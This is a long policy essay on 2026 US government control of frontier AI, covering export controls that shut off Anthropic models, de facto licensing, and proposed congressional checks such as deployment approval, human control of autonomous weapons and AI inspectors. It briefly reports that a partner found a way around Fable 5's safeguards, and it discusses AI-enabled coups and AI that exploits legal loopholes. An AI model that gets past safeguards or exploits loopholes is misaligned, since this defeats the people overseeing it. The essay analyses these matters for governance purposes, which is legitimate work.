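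A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model with added safeguards, to the public. Three days after that, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

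The two sides disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which existed in other public models.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets officials impose a license requirement on one company immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited both a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation against exports that could reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China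 and Russia.

Neither ground is likely to cover a customer who types a question into a model. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had concluded that using software remotely is not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that a user sees the model's answers but not its code or weights, the numbers that make up the model. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on those answers. But the same regulations exempt the compiled form of ordinary software when a foreigner receives it inside the United States, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

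In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, but the bill was still pending in June. The executive branch acted as if it already had this power, although the House thought a new law was needed to grant it.

### What Congress and the courts did in 19 days

The controls lasted 18 days, and Anthropic began to restore access on the 19th, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

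| Date in 2026 | Days after the letter | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 16 | 4 | Bloomberg publishes the letter; members of Congress react with caution and skepticism |
| June 18 | 6 | Four House members send the commerce secretary 12 questions |
| June 23 | 11 | A customer of Anthropic sues the government |
| June 26 | 14 | The department lets selected partners use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | 18 | The department lifts the controls |
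| July 1 | 19 | Anthropic begins to restore access |

Two Democrats and two Republicans signed the House letter, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 statute. They requested answers by June 26, but a letter from four members can't compel a reply or suspend an order.

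Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, filed the lawsuit. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order applied to them. Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Unlike most war powers suits, Legion's case had a concrete injury, an ongoing action and a remedy that a judge could order. But the company dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. No judge decided whether the department had exceeded its powers.

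Before the June 12 letter, Just Security published a prediction that courts would immediately frustrate any permitting system without plausible backing in a statute. June's events did not really test that prediction, because the department cited a statute and Anthropic chose to negotiate. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's supply chain designation in court, where it had waited 27 days for a judge's first order, and negotiation ended the export controls in less time than that.

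Most of the direct harm was reversible, since customers got the models back. But Legion could not recover the time it lost, and Britain's AI Security Institute had to interrupt its testing of both models. The larger effect was on the next company with a powerful model to release.

### Licensing without a licensing law

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. It said the government had requested the limited release, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

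The GPT-5.6 case is harder for a court to review than the Anthropic order. The government made a request and OpenAI agreed, so a customer who wanted the model would have had trouble finding an order to challenge. But OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the June order.

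Several observers called the result a licensing system. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) did so in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, three days after OpenAI's announcement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly concluded that an order presented as setting up voluntary testing had really set up mandatory advance approval.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gave the fullest version of this argument. He made it in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which the center published, and returned to it in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), a Lawfare analysis. Conner argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who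 gets it early and when the public may have it. A president could use that power to favor one company or political party over another.

Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, but that there should be protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The dispute is therefore mostly about who sets the rules.

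"Licensing" accurately describes what happened to Anthropic, which legally needed a license. The word is less certain to fit other companies' situations, because no company is known to have openly refused a request under the new system. Kessler's remark is the best evidence that a refusal would have consequences.

### Rules that the public cannot read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished a seven-page document dated July 31, but the White House kept it private and explained it only to invited companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders don't know exactly which models it covers or whether foreign governments can be trusted partners.

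On August 4, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking it to explain its standards, its legal authority and how a company could appeal (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but argued that an executive using powers delegated by Congress must keep Congress fully informed, and that a lasting system needed a statute.

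Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued. On October 30 the administration withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The administration did this despite a September agreement between the two sides, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

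Unlike a covert cyberattack, the June 12 action became known the same day, because two popular products stopped working. But the standard that officials would apply next time remained hidden, which makes it difficult for Congress to judge whether they are treating companies alike.

### Decades of decisions in a few years

The events of 2026 depended only on Congress being as slow as usual. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research nonprofit Forethought, makes a stronger version of the argument, adding that AI will speed up the events Congress has to respond to. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI ability that occurs when AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

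They argue that human research effort grows by a few percent a year, while AI's capacity for research grows much faster because companies buy more chips, train better models and get more work out of each chip. This makes little difference while AI can do only part of a researcher's job. Once AI can do nearly all of the job, total research effort would grow at a rate closer to AI's, and a century of technological progress might fit into a decade or less.

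MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a period to bring a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. Governments might have to deal with new weapons of mass destruction, competition for resources in space and the moral status of digital minds. People could postpone some of these questions until more capable AI can help, but they would have to answer others before then.

If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, there would be 20 years' worth of technical change in the two-year term of one Congress, and almost five months' worth in the 14 days between Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution in 1973 and the votes that overrode it. Congress would take just as long to respond as before, but an executive decision might become irreversible much sooner.

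Technical progress and political decisions don't have to speed up equally. Many inventions need no new law, and laboratory experiments, factories and power plants take time even if AI designs them. The executive would also have trouble understanding so much change. Its advantage is that one official can act by letter while Congress is still looking for a majority.

### How fast AI research is moving

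In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may share Claude's blind spots.

The share of work that AI leads is different from the speed of progress. Suppose a project consists of tasks done one after another, and AI finishes its 26 percent instantly while people do the rest at their usual pace. The project would take 74 percent as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work instantly. Real research isn't so orderly, and AI may also help people with the tasks they lead, but the calculation shows that a 26 percent share is far from an intelligence explosion. The share's rise from under 1 percent to 26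 percent in six months is more striking than its size.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to additional computing power and organizational investment.

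In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different account. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, but AI was changing quickly enough in 2026 that both statements could have been accurate when the company made them.

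AI is doing a growing share of the research, but these figures don't show progress at close to ten times the old rate. The slower version of the argument doesn't depend on that rate, because Congress failed to keep up with a letter in June.

### Designs for a national AI project

The June order left AI companies in private hands. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028, in which the leading companies would work under, or merge into, the national security side of government. He thought the companies might agree more or less voluntarily, and that their relationship with the Pentagon could resemble that of a defense contractor such as Lockheed Martin.

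Aschenbrenner thought Congress would probably have to take part, because the project would cost trillions of dollars and would need checks and balances. He trusted the constitutional system with such power more than he trusted a private company's chief executive. He made a general case for government control but gave little detail on what Congress would approve or when.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Congress would decide whether to start the project, but the commission also wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, which would give Congress fewer occasions to reconsider.

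In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. They advise against a single centralized AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government builds one anyway, they want its plans to include safeguards against a coup from the start. They also recommend technical experts who work for the legislature, AI from several suppliers for the military, and limits on how many AI systems one person can direct.

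Congress has designed oversight for a secret technology before. In 1946, it transferred the atomic program from the Army to a civilian commission whose members needed Senate confirmation. The commission had to keep a new joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". That arrangement would address much of the secrecy problem in a national AI project, but Congress did not adopt it until a year after the executive had built and used the bomb.

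The recent proposals focus more on Congress than on the courts. A company that the government forced into a project could sue, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's actions, but one that had agreed to join would have few grounds to sue. Conner proposes judicial review of any order restricting a model, mandatory disclosure, and perhaps a congressional power to override the order. After *Chadha*, the president could veto such an override.

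### Whether the executive would need Congress's money

The strongest objection to the idea that Congress would act too late is that a national AI project would need its funding. A president who wanted hundreds of billions of dollars for computing centers would need a majority in both houses before building them. If Congress provided the money one year at a time, the president would have to ask for it every year.

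In July, Kessler went before the House Foreign Affairs Committee to defend the export control bureau's request to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Members also asked about the Anthropic letter. Kessler told them that no other agencies had formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of giving it more money to enforce them. These questions were useful, but members asked them after the models had returned.

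The same episode shows the limits of the objection. Congress's control of money is a weak check on a president who directs private companies, though it is a strong one on a government-funded project. Sending a letter to Anthropic cost almost nothing. The June order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", but it also directs the budget office to look for money in existing grant programs. AI companies already raise private money for their chips and data centers, so a president could gain a great deal of control over frontier AI without the government paying to build it.

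Congress can also fund a project without knowing what it is, as most members did with the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading an investigation of war spending, asked about a large plant in Washington state. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to stop asking. The administration did not brief House leaders until February 1944, about a year and a half after the Army took charge of the project, and it did so because it needed more money.

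A national AI project would be harder to hide, since its data centers would use as much power as cities and thousands of people already know how the companies work. Congress would probably hear about it early enough to attach conditions to its funding. But if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace of change, ten years' worth of technical progress could happen between annual budgets.

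## Proposals to let Congress act in time

Congress can't debate a three-minute cyberattack before it ends, so reformers have looked for decisions it could make at another time. These include whether the executive may use an AI system at all, what the system may do without a person, and how long a president's authority should last without a vote. Other reformers would give Congress its own AI or build legal limits into the executive's AI. Almost all of these proposals need a new statute, which the president could veto.

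### Approval before deployment

The second premise of the argument is that no step in a fast decision requires Congress or a court to act. Congress could change that by making its approval a condition of using certain AI systems. The most detailed plan of this kind comes from O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. O'Keefe, the research director of LawAI, wants Congress to name "Protected Use Cases", areas of government work in which an abuse of AI would threaten the constitutional order and would be hard to remedy afterward. The plan would work like this:

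1. Congress lists the protected uses and bans AI from them by default.
2. It exempts low-risk systems, and also testing and development, so that agencies can build prototypes.
3. When an agency wants to use a system, the president sends Congress a detailed proposal. It covers the AI models, the test results, the safeguards, who may operate the system and what changes they may make to it.
4. After negotiations, Congress votes on an ordinary bill that permits this one deployment, perhaps with an expiry date.
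5. All other systems stay banned. Federal employees who willfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties, as do companies that willfully help them.

O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. If one AI system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of a department head. Members of Congress also can't write a rule for every situation a system might face, but they can examine a particular system and reject it for reasons nobody anticipated.

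The plan would also reverse the voting advantage that presidents have in war. A president would need a majority in both houses to use a protected system, and the system would stay off if Congress did nothing.

The main objection is that a gridlocked Congress with little technical knowledge would keep the government from using good tools. O'Keefe calls this concern reasonable, but thinks an AI-driven executive without stronger oversight would be a disaster. He points out that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and even their daily rations. He also proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate staffs for the majority and the minority, security clearances, and secure computers for examining classified systems.

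This shows that Congress can do detailed work, but today's Congress might not do it well. A majority loyal to the president might approve everything he sent, just as party loyalty protected the war with Iran for months. Even so, members would have to put their names to each approval before anyone used the system.

O'Keefe's examples of protected uses are mostly domestic, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, and military deployments inside the United States. Unless Congress added foreign cyber operations to the list, the outcome of Rozenshtein's 3:47 a.m. scenario would not change. If it did, members would have had to approve a system that could attack a foreign military in response to mere reconnaissance. They might have allowed the system only to block intruders.

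Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposes a lighter procedure that would cover such operations. She models it on the covert action law, which requires a presidential finding and a report to Congress. It would apply to high-risk AI tools, including those that could start an armed conflict on their own or cause a diplomatic crisis if another country discovered them.

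Before an agency used such a tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination". The determination would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that the tool was necessary and lawful and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The president would then have to notify certain committees within a short time and keep them informed of significant failures and changes. If this took too much of the president's time, cabinet members could sign instead.

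In her 2025 book, Deeks also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI, which could bring together oversight now divided among several committees. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where she spoke in 2026, she favors procedural rules partly because people agree on them more easily than on substantive ones.

Her statute would require the president to inform Congress, but not to get its consent. To block a tool, members would still have to pass a law, probably over a veto. In the cyber scenario, the attack would still go ahead, but the president would have approved the tool months earlier, after a legal review. The committees would also have known about it and could have put conditions on the tool in a defense bill.

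This proposal is subject to Patel's objection that notification laws assume separate events, while AI may run continuously. She also asks whether Congress would need to see everything the system produces, an inventory, or simulations of how it behaves.

Deeks's proposal partly avoids this problem because it applies to the adoption of a tool, which is a distinct event, and not to each use. The duty to report significant changes raises the problem again, since engineers may update the software every week. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) suggests that, for civilian agencies, the law should specify in advance which changes to an AI model are large enough to require a new procedure. Congress could borrow this approach.

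The military must report sensitive cyber operations to the defense committees within 48 hours. Deeks suggested in 2020 that Congress make a smaller change by requiring these reports to go to the intelligence and foreign affairs committees as well. Another scholar, Eric Jensen, had proposed extending the War Powers Resolution's notice requirement to any use of military capabilities, including cyber tools, that violates another country's sovereignty. Deeks thought this might cover too many operations and that a president would probably veto it.

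### Limits on what machines may do alone

Other proposals target the first premise, that the executive will make or carry out strategic decisions at machine speed. Congress could forbid the executive to make or carry out some of those decisions without human involvement. An autonomous cyber tool, for example, might find targets by itself but have to wait for human confirmation before attacking them. Deeks suggests that legislatures specify which adversaries the military may use such tools against and require "hard stops on escalation". They could also require that the tools' effects be reversible.

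Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, attributes the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy, such as Hegseth's January order that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

Two of the bills show how differently Congress could write such limits. They are the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), which has sponsors from both parties.

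| | HALO Act | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican |
| Human control | A named commander keeps "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force | "Human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses |
| Other checks | Limits on time, area and targets; senior officials review most weapons before development and again before fielding | For five years, a commander or operator checks each target against a source that is not purely AI |
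| Main exemptions | Cyber tools, mines, unarmed platforms and some urgent defenses against incoming weapons | Missile defense and other systems that intercept weapons |
| Reports to Congress | Every six months, on uses and failures | One within a year, including any delays the rules caused |
| Introduced | June 8, 2026 | July 17, 2026 |

The HALO Act would also bar the Pentagon from removing people from the chain of decisions about nuclear weapons. It would order the defense secretary to stop using any existing weapon he could not certify as compliant. But it would let him submit a justification for continuing to use the weapon while he fixed it, so it is unclear how strict the order would be.

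The House bill is looser because its main requirement contains the word "or", so a person who only watches a system and could stop it might count as "human oversight". A supporter of the bill quoted by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) warned about "rubber-stamp approvals", but the bill sets no minimum time for a review.

Its requirement to check each target against another source is more concrete, but it might not have saved the school in Minab. The old intelligence that identified the building as military may well have come from human analysts. If so, that intelligence would have satisfied the requirement, because the bill does not require the second source to be up to date.

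The HALO Act exempts "cyberspace capabilities" from its rules on human control, its senior review and its list of prohibited uses, most likely because the bill borrows heavily from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which also excludes cyber. The counterattack in the 3:47 a.m. scenario would therefore happen just as Rozenshtein described it. The reporting rules do cover cyber tools, so the committees would receive an official account, but possibly six months after they learned of the counterattack from CNN.

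The House bill might reach further, because it does not expressly exempt cyber operations. Its rule on human oversight would probably not apply, since disabling air defenses is probably not an "intentionally lethal purpose". But its duty to verify targets seems to cover any use of force that involves AI, and no person could verify a target in less than a second. Government lawyers might reply that the malware was not a use of force, or that the system was defending the country against a weapon, though the second reply would be weak because the foreign AI had only probed the grid.

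A hard stop like the one Deeks describes would change the scenario most. The system would block the probe and alert an officer, who could wake the president, and she could call congressional leaders before deciding how to respond. Waiting an hour would do little harm if the intruder was only looking around, but it could do a great deal if the probe was the start of an attack. A sensible law would therefore let the system keep defending American networks in the meantime.

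The main objection to such limits, as to a mandatory five-second delay, is that rivals may not accept them. Both bills partly address this by exempting defenses against incoming weapons, where a delay would be most dangerous. Attacks inside foreign networks require such speed less often, because software can block an intruder at once and leave people to decide whether to retaliate.

Neither bill had an easy route to becoming law. The Senate referred the HALO Act to its Armed Services Committee, and LegiScan's *HALO Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors and no later action. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* described the annual defense bill as the most likely place for any limits on military AI.

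The Senate committee had already added some limits to its version of that bill on June 10. The limits, taken mostly from a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write the Pentagon's existing weapons review into law, require that people be able to supervise and stop a system, and bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The Republican majority accepted this language, which is good evidence that the two parties can agree on some limits. However, the text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang adds that the Pentagon office that would test the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

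The House committee left more to the Pentagon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision for new guidelines on software that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force. The guidelines would clearly cover a system like Maven, but the HALO Act might not, because it exempts systems that are not weapons and software that only identifies targets.

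Then the Iran war delayed the defense bill. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July to protest the war. A week later, the House passed its own version by 216 to 212 and arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Congress has the most leverage against a war when the president needs a bill passed, but using that leverage can delay everything else in the bill.

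### Authority that expires unless Congress votes

A third group of proposals would change what happens when Congress does nothing. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit was meant to end military action that Congress had not approved, but presidents have used legal arguments to get around it. In *An Obituary for the War Powers Resolution*, Thompson (2026) calls on Congress to repeal the law and write a new one. She argues that members have little reason to take the political risk of approving a war if they don't have to, and that each failed vote to stop a president emboldens the next president.

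Thompson does not say what the new law should contain, but a 2021 bill by Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders, which Congress did not pass, offers a model. It would have shortened the limit from 60 days to 20 and automatically cut off funding for any operation that Congress had not authorized by then. It also defined hostilities to include lethal force used from a distance. A president could not have vetoed the cutoff, because it would have taken effect under existing law without a new act of Congress.

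In the Iran war, a 20-day limit would have expired around March 22, about two weeks before the ceasefire. Members who had voted against ending the war would have had to vote to authorize it or let the money run out. Some who preferred not to take a position might have refused to authorize it, though a Republican majority might still have done so.

The usual objection is that a sudden loss of funds would endanger troops in the field. Congress could answer it by funding a safe withdrawal, for which the War Powers Resolution allows up to 30 extra days. A more serious problem is that a president might treat the 20 days as permission and try to do as much damage as possible before they ran out. The first weeks of bombing in Iran showed that fast targeting software makes even a short limit long enough for a very destructive war.

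The same 2021 bill would have ended any declared national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Under current law, Congress has to pass a joint resolution to end one. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

Expiring emergency powers are well suited to Rozenshtein's other scenario, in which the crisis lasts 48 hours but the surveillance continues. After 30 days, the president would need a majority in Congress to continue it. The main weakness is that government lawyers might find a legal basis for the surveillance that doesn't depend on an emergency.

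The Supreme Court could also restore Congress's power by overruling *INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 decision that makes orders from Congress subject to a presidential veto. The case for overruling it starts with Justice White's dissent, in which he argued that modern government depends on Congress lending broad powers to the executive, and that without a way to take them back, Congress must either write every detail itself or give up control. He also noted that agencies routinely make binding rules without a vote in either house.

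Supporters of *Chadha* reply that the Constitution plainly sends such measures to the president, and that a quick vote in Congress can be arbitrary, as the House's vote on Chadha was. Congress can't overrule the decision by statute, and a constitutional amendment would need two-thirds of both houses, as a veto override does, and then approval by 38 states.

Overruling *Chadha* would probably have made the June 2026 resolution against the Iran war binding, but only on day 115. An expiry date, which Congress can attach to any power it grants, would take effect sooner. It needs no change in constitutional law, because the power ends on schedule without a new order from Congress.

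None of this would stop a three-minute cyberattack. But if Cyber Command's authority to run the automated system expired every year, the president would need a new vote to keep the system after the attack, and members of Congress would know what it had done. Such a rule would also weaken the attack as a precedent, because government lawyers could hardly treat Congress's silence as acceptance if the authority lapsed without a vote.

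### Faster overseers

The third premise is that Congress and the courts can't speed up enough to matter. One response is to give them AI as well. Caputo argues that agencies' work has become so complex that judges and legislators can't evaluate its substance and mostly check whether officials followed the right procedure. AI could let them query a huge record with little effort and find the assumptions on which a decision depends.

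Caputo also wants agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on every AI system that contributes to an official action. It would record the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Caputo is writing about civilian regulation, but a classified version would help a committee find out which model the military had used in a strike and whether anyone had tested it for that purpose.

Congress would also need people who understand the answers. Deeks suggests short courses in machine learning for committee staff, and visits to watch the military test its systems. She adds that Congress could ask the military which foreign networks it has already placed software in, since it could later use that access for an attack. This is one of the few questions about a fast operation that members can ask at Congress's usual pace.

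*Rapid fire governance*, an online essay about redesigning democracy for advanced AI, proposes automated inspectors that would work for Congress and read every input, output and chain of reasoning of the executive's AI systems. Both branches would vet the inspectors for impartiality. Congress would have as much computing power as the executive, and could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computers if the inspectors found a violation.

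This plan faces two strong objections. The first is that a system that can read all the executive's secrets would be an extraordinary target for foreign spies. The essay suggests a partial answer in its plan for auditing AI companies, in which the auditing software would keep no memory of what it saw unless it found something wrong.

The second objection is that suspending payments by a vote of Congress, without the president's signature, would be unconstitutional under *Chadha*. Congress could get a similar result by paying for the computers in short installments that stop unless it renews them.

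In the cyber scenario, an inspector would detect the counterattack immediately, so Congress would no longer depend on CNN for the news. The malware would still finish its work by 3:50 a.m., probably before any member had read the alert. An inspector could prevent the damage only if it had the power to stop the system itself, but then a second machine would be making a strategic decision on behalf of the legislature.

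Faster analysis also does little when the delay is political. Congress knew about the Iran war from the first day, and members could see without software that it was large, costly and unauthorized. The war's opponents lacked a majority, and faster procedures would not have given them one. If Thompson is right about failed votes, holding them sooner might even have encouraged Trump.

AI tools can help a committee understand records, but Congress must first have the political will to demand those records. Better analysis would not have helped Congress while the White House was withholding the president's 2018 cyber policy.

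The best case for automated reporting is that AI may remove one of Congress's sources of information. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that officials and soldiers exposed the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, and that these disclosures led to reforms. An AI system that replaces those people will not reveal the government's secrets unless its designers build it to. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore ask whether such systems could alert Congress to abuses or comply automatically with its subpoenas.

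Disclosures like these can shift political support as well as provide facts. News of the 3:47 a.m. attack might turn members of Congress against the automated system, especially if the inspectors' records showed that the foreign AI had only been looking around.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The remaining proposal is "law-following AI", meaning systems designed to refuse illegal actions even when an official orders them. A soldier must refuse a clearly unlawful order, and civil servants can face prosecution if they break the law. O'Keefe worries that AI systems will lack these reasons to resist and might obey a president in everything. *Rapid fire governance* similarly calls for a ban on government AI that does not follow the Constitution as judges interpret it.

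Unlike Congress or a court, such a system could stop an unlawful attack in milliseconds, but which attacks it would stop depends on who defines "unlawful".

| Who defines "unlawful" | What the system would probably do |
|---|---|
| Justice Department lawyers | Attack, because the operation is too small to be a "war" and puts few Americans at risk |
| The courts | Attack, because judges have avoided ruling on such questions |
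| Congress, through the War Powers Resolution | Unclear, because the law does not define "hostilities" |
| Congress, through a specific ban on automatic counterattacks | Block the probe and wait for a person |
| The company that trained the model | Depends on its own rules, which the military may not accept |

By default, the executive's own lawyers would probably decide how a law-following AI system interprets the law. An executive order of February 2025 binds all executive branch employees to the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general. If officials applied the same rule to software, the system would follow the law as the president understood it. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore ask whether Congress should reform the Office of Legal Counsel to keep it from approving harmful uses of AI through biased opinions.

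Leaving the definition to companies creates a different problem, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Even people who agree with Anthropic's limits may not want a private company to decide what the armed forces can lawfully do.

A specific statute would work best, because engineers could turn it into a test that the software applies before acting. "Do not attack foreign military systems without human approval" is much easier to program than "do not start a war without Congress". Law-following AI would therefore be most useful for enforcing limits that Congress had already set. It would help little where the law is vague or disputed, as it is for most small uses of force.

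Engineers would also have to make the limits hard to exploit. An enemy that knew American software would never strike a hospital's network could launch its own attacks from such a network. A commander would then want a way to override the limit, but a president could also use it to get around the law. Congress could require a named officer to approve each override and the system to report it to a committee at once.

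O'Keefe accepts that obedience to the law is not enough, because a capable AI system will find loopholes, which are legal to use. He thinks a system also needs something like good character to guide it in cases the law doesn't cover. Congress can't define good character in a statute, but its members could look for it in a system's test results before voting on whether the government may use the system.
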